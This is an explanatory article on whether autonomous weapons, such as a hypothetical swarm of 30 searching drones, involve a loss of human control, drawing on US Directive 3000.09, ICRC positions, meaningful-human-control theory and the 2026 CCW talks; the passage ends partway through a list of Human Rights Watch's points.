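# Loss of human control over present-day autonomous weapons

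## Autonomous weapons and the meanings of control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have relied on such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Cheap drones and image-recognition software have since extended the idea to land warfare, and governments have spent more than ten years in Geneva discussing whether to restrict it. Much of that discussion is about control. Critics say these weapons involve a loss of human control, while defenders reply that a weapon carrying out a lawful order within its limits is under control like any other. AI safety researchers also use the phrase "loss of control", but they mean the much larger problem of AI systems that nobody can correct or shut down.

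### One order and its settings

In a hypothetical operation, a commander launches 30 one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike, with an order to clear military vehicles from a box marked on a map within one hour. The box holds 500 vehicles, and nobody has counted how many are military.

If each drone hits one vehicle, the attack destroys at most 30. The order doesn't specify which 30. There are about 10^48 ways to pick 30 vehicles out of 500, so if all 500 were military, the same order could result in any of them. The settings that people enter before launch and the software on board together narrow down the possibilities.

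| Setting | What people fix before launch | What software works out in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The edges of the box | Whether the drone, and the vehicle in front of it, are inside |
| Time limit | One hour | The minute of each strike and the order in which strikes happen |
| Target profile | The pattern of shape, heat, movement or other sensor data that stands for "military vehicle" | Whether an object fits the pattern, and which of the fitting objects to attack |
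| Rules of engagement | Instructions on when force is permissible, for example no strikes near a clinic | Whether such a rule applies at this spot, so far as engineers could turn it into something a sensor measures |
| Abort link | A radio channel for calling off the attack, and a fallback if jamming cuts it | Whether the link still works, and so whether the fallback applies |

Some of these settings are official policy in the United States. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to finish their attacks within a time and area that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so has to break off or get further input from an operator. The department also wants clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the ability to disengage or deactivate AI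 systems that behave in unintended ways. An American version of the 30-drone attack would therefore need at least a defined area, a time limit and some means of shutting the drones down, but it would not need a person to look at each vehicle before the drone dives.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In the same directive, the department calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. The test is what role the person plays, not how intelligent the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to be used only against individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

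The 30 drones count as autonomous because of how the glossary defines a "specific target group." The group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or type of target, such as "military vehicles in the box." If the commander had sent the drones against one tank column that a scout had just filmed, the department could have called the same hardware semi-autonomous.

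Even that case can become unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they did, they would be searching an area for things that fit a description, much as the drones in the box do.

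The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, uses a definition close to the American one. Outlook India reports that the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. According to the ICRC, sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile that people defined beforehand. The person who activates the weapon may therefore not know exactly which object it will hit, or when.

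A commander who chooses a target profile still leaves the weapon to select the targets, under a draft definition that states have discussed in Geneva. The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) covers a weapon that identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator has set the target's parameters. In September 2026, according to a UN transcript, the group heard that a weapon remains autonomous when people name a class of targets and the system determines which objects within the class to engage. That describes the clear-the-area order almost exactly. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, as another UN transcript records, but states did not agree on a treaty.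 At a review conference in November, states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal force open, as reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Most military drones do not meet any of these definitions. A person flies a remotely piloted drone and picks its target, even if software helps with navigation. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts three to six people in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone: a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides to attack. The drone also needs an unbroken radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can cut.

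Terminal guidance, or last-mile autonomy, addresses the broken link with software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to a target a person has already chosen. Outlook India reports that Ukraine's defence ministry has described interceptor drones that can finish the pursuit themselves once the operator has selected the incoming drone and given the command to engage. The US Department of Defense counts terminal guidance as semi-autonomous so long as the operator keeps the decision over what to engage. The classification is less clear when a person picks a place and software picks the object there, as reportedly happened when a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

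Software that only recommends targets is different because it fires nothing. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected Hamas targets in Gaza. Vesti.bg relays press reports that early in the war a person may have spent only 20 seconds checking a target. Israel disputes this account and describes Lavender as a tool that assists its analysts. Such a system falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon because a person approves each strike. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the CSIS paper, want the definition to cover whatever system makes the decision, so software that commands other weapons would itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator.

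### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort these arrangements by a person's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon does not attack until someone selects or approves the target. With a person on the loop, it attacks unless someone watching stops it. With a person out of the loop, it attacks without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these labels to the directive's categories: semi-autonomous weapons have a person in the loop, operator-supervised weapons have a person on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have a person out of the loop.

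These terms match official rules only loosely. Before the 2023 revision of the directive, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the Pentagon did not ban autonomous weapons. The phrase has since entered American targeting doctrine. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision of that doctrine approved in April 2026 treats a human in the loop as current practice and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive itself requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that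 this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

The labels are a poor guide to actual control because they describe a person's place in the process but not what that person knows or has time to do. A person in the loop of the 30-drone attack would have to approve 30 strikes in an hour, or one every two minutes if they were evenly spaced. If the drones all reached the box together, the person would have only seconds, and approval might become a reflex. Heidy Khlaaf, who studies the safety of AI systems, told Democracy Now! that people are prone to accept algorithmic recommendations without corroborating them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

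A weapon that fires without anyone's approval can, however, be quite predictable. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends warships, searches for, tracks and engages threats without operator input during the engagement (Sari, 2026). Yet the crew that switches it on at sea, with a missile on the way, has a good idea of what it will shoot at. They may know more about the result than a person in the loop who has only a few seconds to judge each vehicle.

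The label also depends on how people operate the weapon. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which would put the person in the loop. A change in procedure could turn the same aircraft into a fully autonomous weapon without any change to its hardware.

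### How common such weapons are

How widespread full autonomy is in late 2026 depends on what one counts. Autonomous Weapons Watch, a monitoring project whose findings Vesti.bg reports, had seen no weapon in routine use by August 2026 that acted fully autonomously from detection to strike, though terminal guidance was already in mass use. The CSIS paper similarly states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but it later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". There are also scattered reports of single uses. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and analysts still disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2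 chose its own targets in Libya, which its manufacturer denies. GIGA, a German research institute, by contrast writes of "heavy AWS deployment" (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems) in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan. These claims are hard to reconcile unless they rest on different definitions. Autonomous weapons are old and fairly common if the term includes defensive guns like the Phalanx and the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted for enemy radars since the early 1990s. For drones that search the ground for vehicles or people and choose among them, the evidence is thin and often second-hand, and the clear-the-area order is probably still a step beyond routine practice.

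### Three senses of control

"Control" has at least three meanings in debates about autonomous weapons. Control over the weapon means that it stays within the limits people set and that people can stop it. Control over the attack means that a person knows and chooses what is struck, when and where. Control over AI in general means that humanity can still correct or shut down the AI systems it has built.

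Suppose all 30 drones stay inside the box, each destroys a military vehicle within the hour, and the abort link works throughout. The commander has had full control over the weapon but much less control over the attack. The commander chose a place, an hour and a type of object, but nobody chose, or knew in advance, that one drone would hit a fuel truck near a bridge and not the armoured carrier behind it. The size of this gap in control depends on what is in the box. If it had held only 30 tanks in an empty desert, the commander's settings would have determined nearly everything about the attack. With 500 vehicles in the box, some of them perhaps civilian, the software determines much more of it.

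The reverse can happen with a weapon that nobody calls autonomous. An operator studies the video, picks out one truck and locks terminal guidance onto it. Then jamming cuts the link, and a bus pulls up beside the truck. A person had control over the attack when choosing the target, time and place, but control over the weapon has been lost because no one can call it back. If a navigation fault carries a drone out of the box and into a village, people have lost control in both senses.

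None of these cases has changed human control over AI as a whole. The drones explode or run out of battery, and engineers can rewrite their software before the next launch. People who worry about losing control in this widest sense usually mean control of far more capable systems, up to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

Suppose 30 drones do as ordered and destroy 30 vehicles that no person picked. The four main views differ on whether anyone has lost control, and of what. Some hold that a weapon is under control if it obeys. Others hold that control ends once the machine chooses the target. A third group considers literal obedience already a failure of alignment, the fit between what a system does and what its users want from it. A fourth would keep the phrase "loss of control" for AI that nobody can stop.

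## The view that a weapon following lawful orders is under control

People who hold this view would say that the commander of the 30 drones has not lost control of them. Officials approved the weapon, engineers tested it, and instructors trained its crew. The commander then chose the area and the hour and gave a lawful order, which the drones carried out. Nobody picked the individual vehicles, but armed forces have always exercised most of their control before the moment of firing, through decisions that many people make.

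Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, made this argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Ekelhof objected that treaty debates tend to picture one operator and one weapon, when air forces divide the work among many people. Before any aircraft takes off, analysts study possible targets, lawyers check them, planners match a munition to each one, and a commander approves the plan. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the target, and relies on what other people have put in the mission file. If control required the person releasing the weapon to have judged the target personally, much ordinary bombing would not count as under human control.

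A mistake made early in the targeting process can lead to a strike on the wrong target. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility in the early days of the war in Iran, reportedly because of outdated data. Closer human control when the weapon was released might not have helped, since the error was already in the target data. The case supports the claim that people exercise control early in the process, but it hardly shows that they exercised it well.

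### From weapon review to launch

For the 30 drones, the chain would begin long before the order. Lawyers review whether the weapon is consistent with the law of war. Testers try it against an adversary who adapts, and for a drone that recognises vehicles, this would include decoys and jamming. They also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If a software update changes how the weapon operates, they test it again. The armed services write tactics for its use and certify that operators understand what it can and cannot do.

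The later stages are specific to each operation. Rules of engagement might forbid strikes near a clinic. Whoever approves the target decides whether "military vehicles in this box" is a good enough description to attack. A planner may then choose a different weapon for part of the job, such as a remotely piloted drone for a market street, and use the searching drones only for the open ground beyond. The final controls are the edges of the box, the one-hour limit and the abort link. By launch, people have ruled out many of the ways the attack could go wrong, with test results available and more time to think than anyone watching a video feed would have.

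### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy follows the same logic. Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon, and the policy sets no minimum. Choosing the box, the hour and the target profile might therefore be enough for the 30 drones, if the commander understands how they behave and has a fair idea of what is in the box.

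Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Instead, the directive sets procedures, and the main one for most new autonomous weapons is a senior review.

The US Department of Defense requires three of its most senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. At the first review they check, among other things, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second they check that the weapon has been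 tested under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If the algorithms, the intended targets or the environment change substantially, the weapon must pass both reviews again. A drone approved for hunting tanks in a desert would probably need new approval before anyone used it to hunt trucks in a city.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

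- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and similar platforms against sudden or massed attack, so long as they select only objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jammers

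The 30 drones fit none of these exemptions. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and Congress must then be notified.

A weapon that cannot stay within its limits of time and area must break off its attack if jamming has cut the link, since it cannot receive further input from an operator. This rule protects people outside the permitted area only to the extent that the weapon computes its position correctly. An enemy who feeds it false satellite signals could lead it into a village while its software still computes a position inside the limits. The directive addresses that danger through testing and cybersecurity, and aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The glossary adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a force could reach only by never attacking.

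The directive is less clear about how far people must be able to intervene while a weapon is in flight. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani read it as requiring that commanders and operators be able to override a weapon when necessary. The text is less strict than that, since it requires a means of shutting weapons down but treats operator override during an attack as the defining feature of one type of autonomous weapon, the operator-supervised type. A Pentagon official went further than Mako and Al-Thani, telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which sets out how to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further operator input.

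### Command in place of control

Some defenders of this view would give up the word "control". Treaty debates have produced the standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to keep real rather than nominal control over each use of force. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that this standard assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them. They expect the human role to shift from control to command as machines become more autonomous, and they want the standard to change accordingly.

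The proposal is modelled on mission command, a way of leading that goes back to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk. Subordinates work out how to achieve it and use their initiative when circumstances change. In the Australian military doctrine on which the proposal draws, the commander's intent is a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose ...", and mission command is impossible without it.

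Mission command fits a human subordinate better than it fits a drone. Suppose the purpose of clearing the box is to let a brigade use the road through it. A captain who found the enemy driving away from the road might see that the purpose had been achieved and hold fire. A drone that compares shapes with a target profile would keep attacking whatever matched, because nobody has given it the purpose in a form it can use. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, rating several principles of mission command "Yes and No" on whether a machine can meet them, depending on the machine's abilities and role.

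Replacing "control" with "command" also weakens the requirement. The Australian doctrine lists responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership as the elements of command, while control is a narrower authority over how subordinates carry out orders. A commander can thus have full command of an operation but little control over its execution. Under meaningful human command, it may be possible to identify the person responsible for the 30 strikes, but it doesn't follow that this person, or anyone, chose the 30 vehicles.

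### The comparison with missiles and shells

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a weapon can be under control even though nobody can stop it after launch. They point out that a gun crew cannot recall an artillery shell, and a ship's crew cannot recall many kinds of homing missile, yet few people would say the gunners lost control when they fired.

The closest parallel is a missile that locks on after launch. It flies towards the place where the crew expects the target, switches on its seeker and homes in on what the seeker detects. The US Department of Defense counts such missiles as semi-autonomous when crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the "acquisition basket", the area the seeker covers when it switches on. The crew controls the missile by limiting what the seeker will find. On the chain-of-command view, the order to clear the box controls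 the weapon in the same way, with a larger basket and a longer search.

Size and time matter a great deal, however. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres during a shell's one-minute flight, but 30 kilometres during the drones' hour-long flight. If it could drive in any direction, the area where it might be would be 3,600 times larger. The commander's information from launch is still roughly correct when the shell lands, but it may be badly out of date when the last drone dives. New vehicles can also enter the box during the hour, including civilian ones that no reconnaissance flight has seen.

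The two weapons also behave differently when the target has gone. A shell still lands near the spot the gunners aimed at, a risk they accepted when they chose it. A searching drone carries on until it finds something else that fits the profile, because its commander chose a type of object and left the place open within the box.

This difference can favour the drone. The shell will also hit a bus that has just pulled up where the truck was, while a drone with good recognition software could turn away. The US government argued similarly in a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that automated target selection can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Greater accuracy would make the drone a better weapon than the shell, but it would not show that a person had chosen what the drone struck. American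 policy requires senior review for the drones but exempts the missile, so it only partly reflects the comparison.

### Which governments hold this view

The United States defends this view most explicitly. At the treaty talks in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. Its delegates argue that the law of war already demands human judgment where it matters, such as in telling combatants from civilians, and that a fixed standard would hamper American forces against enemies who ignore it. They also argue that people remain accountable throughout, because commanders set the limits of the mission and lawyers review the weapon before anyone uses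 it.

Other governments refer to human control or involvement but define it loosely enough to include decisions made before launch. In 2019, Australia gave the Geneva talks a paper on its "system of control", which runs from law and design through testing and training to evaluation after an attack. In its policy since 2022, Britain has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" and accepted that people can exercise control by setting a system's operating limits in advance. Russia argued in 2019 that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. An outsider could ask Australia whether each stage had taken place, but would have almost nothing to check under Russia's approach.

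### Changes to American policy in 2026

The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 moves some decisions further from the moment of firing. It anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Consistent with the chain-of-command view, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

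On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update is to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". For one-way drones, corrective action could mean calling them off in flight or only correcting the software before the next launch. The memorandum also treats companies as a threat to control, and bars suppliers from disabling or altering an AI system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves.

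The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December no new directive had been published, and the 2023 text still seems to be in force. The department could have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, although the law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days. Meanwhile it is building a new organisation to use the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, which should start operating by 1 October 2027.

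A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, though he also saw a chance for Congress to write human judgment into law.

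In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would require a way to intervene in or terminate a weapon's operation, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The draft would set out a clearer duty to be able to stop a weapon than the directive does. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the office that would check whether weapons work as expected faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A House version left more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate draft would pass.

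If armed forces control weapons mainly before launch, the quality of that control depends on the people who review, test and monitor them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The sample was small and included tools that are not weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, which is one of the stages on which the view relies. Officials on four projects reported requirements that did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that teaches those principles had filled 3 of its 10 posts.

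The department is also shortening some stages. A memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days of lawyers receiving the information they need. It also directs the services not to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The shorter process is reasonable for a defensive weapon with a narrow purpose, but it would be harder to justify for drones that search a populated area.

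### What the limits leave open

The main objection is that limits on the attack area do not determine what the drones hit inside it. Just Security gives the example of a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives. If the drones then searched the area for single tanks, they would arguably break the chain of human judgment that had justified the attack, and it is unclear how far the commander who approved the attack would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

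Defenders of this view can answer that orders have always left some details open. A patrol told to destroy enemy armour along a road decides which vehicle to attack first. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. A commander who intends to destroy any military vehicle in the box therefore intends to destroy the fuel truck near the bridge, even without knowing that it is there.

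They can also answer that a commander who finds the order too open should tighten it. If the 500 vehicles were all military and evenly spread, a box with sides a quarter as long would hold about 31 of them. The number of possible sets of 30 targets would fall from about 10^48 to 31. Shortening the hour or narrowing the target profile would help similarly.

The commander can also use test results to gain some control over the odds. Suppose the software finds every military vehicle but also mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one, and the drones choose at random among the vehicles that fit the profile. If 300 of the 500 vehicles are military, about 302 will fit, and the drones will hit a civilian vehicle in roughly one attack out of five. If only 10 are military, about 15 will fit, 5 of them civilian, and the drones will strike all 15.

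The drones, the order and the error rate are the same in both cases. The result depends on how many vehicles of each kind are in the box, and nobody in the hypothetical operation has counted them. The case for control through the chain of command is therefore strong when people know what the weapon will find, as when a warship faces incoming missiles or tanks stand in an empty desert, but much weaker for a box of 500 uncounted vehicles. A smaller box and a shorter search help only if the commander knows roughly where the military vehicles are, and armies want drones that search largely because commanders often don't know this. A commander with a full count and precise positions could have assigned an ordinary guided missile to each military vehicle.

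## The view that control is lost when the machine chooses the target

When drones search for their own targets, software chooses what they strike. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argue that this weakens human control over the attack even if every drone works perfectly.

They start by arguing that the person launching the weapon probably won't know who or what it will hit, or when or where, as the ICRC says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The commander of the 30 drones might learn only afterwards, if at all, that families were crossing the bridge when a drone hit the fuel truck beside it. Someone who had picked out that truck in advance would have had a reason to look at the bridge.

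In *Target profiles* (2020), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that works on weapons and the law, describes a weapon's "envelope". This is the time and space in which the weapon senses, analyses and applies force without any person taking part. For the drones, the envelope is the box and the hour. An anti-vehicle mine goes through the same steps with a pressure plate and no software, and its envelope can last for decades. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also notes that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

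The American delegation in Geneva gives the example of a tank-hunting missile in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020). An operator can fire the missile at one chosen tank, or send it to loiter over an area and select tanks itself. The critics' objection applies only to the second use, in which no person chooses the tank.

On this view, a delay between the decision and the strike matters much less. According to a UN transcript, one delegation said during the September 2026 session that the essential question was who determines the target, and that the precise moment of engagement was secondary. A person who chooses a particular tank has still made the main decision, even if the missile takes ten minutes to reach it.

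In its strong form, the argument would mean that nobody ever controls an attack by an autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) describes target selection without human intervention as the "definitional core" of such a weapon. But a commander who uses one to attack 30 tanks in an empty desert knows nearly everything about the result, so the strong form goes too far. The ICRC more moderately argues that autonomous weapons reduce a user's ability to control force, and that strict limits on their use would let operators keep control and judgment. Control over the attack is then a matter of degree, and it depends largely on how much the commander has left for the software to decide.

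### Why unpredictability is a separate objection

The ICRC's 2021 position would ban all unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it describes as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would include weapons that attack only objects. A commander who does not know which vehicle each drone will hit may still know how often the software makes mistakes and in what conditions, but with an unpredictable weapon the commander lacks that knowledge too.

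Suppose testers find that 1 strike in 100 hits a civilian vehicle. If the errors are independent, an attack with 30 drones will hit at least one civilian vehicle about 26 per cent of the time, and three or more only about once in 300 attacks. But all 30 drones run the same software, so a condition such as low sunlight could confuse them all at once. In that case, 99 attacks might hit no civilian vehicles and the hundredth might destroy 30. Both cases average 0.3 civilian vehicles per attack, so a commander who knows only the average can't tell whether the drones will err independently or together.

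Tighter limits don't fully solve this problem. A smaller box puts fewer vehicles at risk, but the commander still can't estimate what will happen to those inside it. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, and each duty involves some estimate before the attack. The ICRC is especially worried about non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input. It claims that such AI "exponentially increases unpredictability", but offers no measurement to support "exponentially".

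Every weapon is unpredictable to some extent, since shells scatter and missiles fail. A ban on unpredictable weapons therefore needs a threshold. According to a UN transcript, one delegation proposed in September that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and to ensure that its effects comply with the law. Under that test, 30 drones with well-understood errors could pass even if nobody knew which trucks they would hit.

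### From Article 36 to tracking and tracing

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and Heather Roff and Moyes explained the reasoning in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. But a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising control in any substantial sense. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude both cases.

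Roff and Moyes listed what meaningful human control would require. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and where they are using it. People must be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. The list is useful, but it doesn't show why meeting these requirements would amount to control.

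Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers in Delft, tried to supply that explanation in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for systems made up of people and machines.

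The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test this by changing a fact and asking whether the behaviour changes as those people's reasons would require. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible. This condition partly addresses the "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

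The 30 drones track some of the commander's reasons. If a vehicle in the box turns out to be a bus, a drone with good recognition software leaves it alone, as the commander would want. If a tank crew climbs out and surrenders beside the tank, the commander would have a strong reason to wait, but the drone attacks because the tank still matches the target profile. For the same reason, it attacks an army truck full of prisoners. Tracking applies to people and machines together, so an observer who sees the surrender can correct the failure by calling off the drone, but only while the abort link works.

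Tracing could fail even if everyone does their job well. An engineer may know that the software mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one but know nothing about the box, while the commander may know the map but not the error rate. Neither can foresee that the drones will destroy about 5 civilian vehicles if only 10 of the 500 are military. In practice, meeting the condition would mean giving the commander the test results and a rough count of the vehicles before launch.

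A weapon can also meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. An anti-vehicle mine is easy to understand, so tracing is possible, but it fails at tracking because it explodes under a bus as readily as under a tank. Software that nearly always attacked what the commander would have attacked might track well even if nobody understood why it worked.

Neither of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control requires a person to pick each target. A hurried operator who approves a strike every few seconds could fail both conditions, while the crew of a ship with an automatic defensive gun might satisfy both when a missile is approaching. Their account therefore gives critics a sound reason to reject nominal human approval, but it doesn't support the claim that control is lost whenever a machine selects the target.

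### The ICRC's proposed rules

The ICRC wants a treaty with two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law of war, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. The second would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) also asked states to confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". This would allow them to target a tank but not a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, which is a military objective only because of its use.

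| Proposed rule | What it might mean for the 30 drones |
|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | Tests would have to show when and how the recognition software fails |
| No direct targeting of people | The drones could attack vehicles, even though people inside would die |
| Type of target | Tanks and armoured carriers would qualify, but a farmer's pickup carrying fighters would not |
| Area | The box might have to shrink until the commander knew roughly what was in it |
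| Duration | The search might have to end before the commander's information went out of date |
| Situation | Civilian traffic in the box could rule out the attack altogether |
| Scale | The order would need a cap on strikes, perhaps well below 30 |

The restriction on situations of use could be the most demanding. In its 2021 position, the ICRC gave the example of using autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Under that rule, the drones could still be used in empty desert, but not in an area with civilian cars in it.

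Stop Killer Robots would likewise prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people rests partly on an ethical objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. According to Anews, the UN human rights office warned that, without a prohibition, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people.

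The ICRC points to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before armies used the weapons widely. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because few armies relied on blinding lasers, while several now see autonomy as a way to deal with jamming and a shortage of drone pilots.

### What the experts agreed on 4 September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on its final, non-binding report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a week later, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said states had agreed on a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and on how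 people exercise that control and judgment. They had also agreed on measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and on responsibility and accountability.

The earlier draft had gone into more detail. In a statement on 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the organisation listed several parts of the draft paragraph on human control that it wanted states to keep:

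- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person could assess legal duties and ethical considerations
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
- assurance that only a human could change the target and the mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

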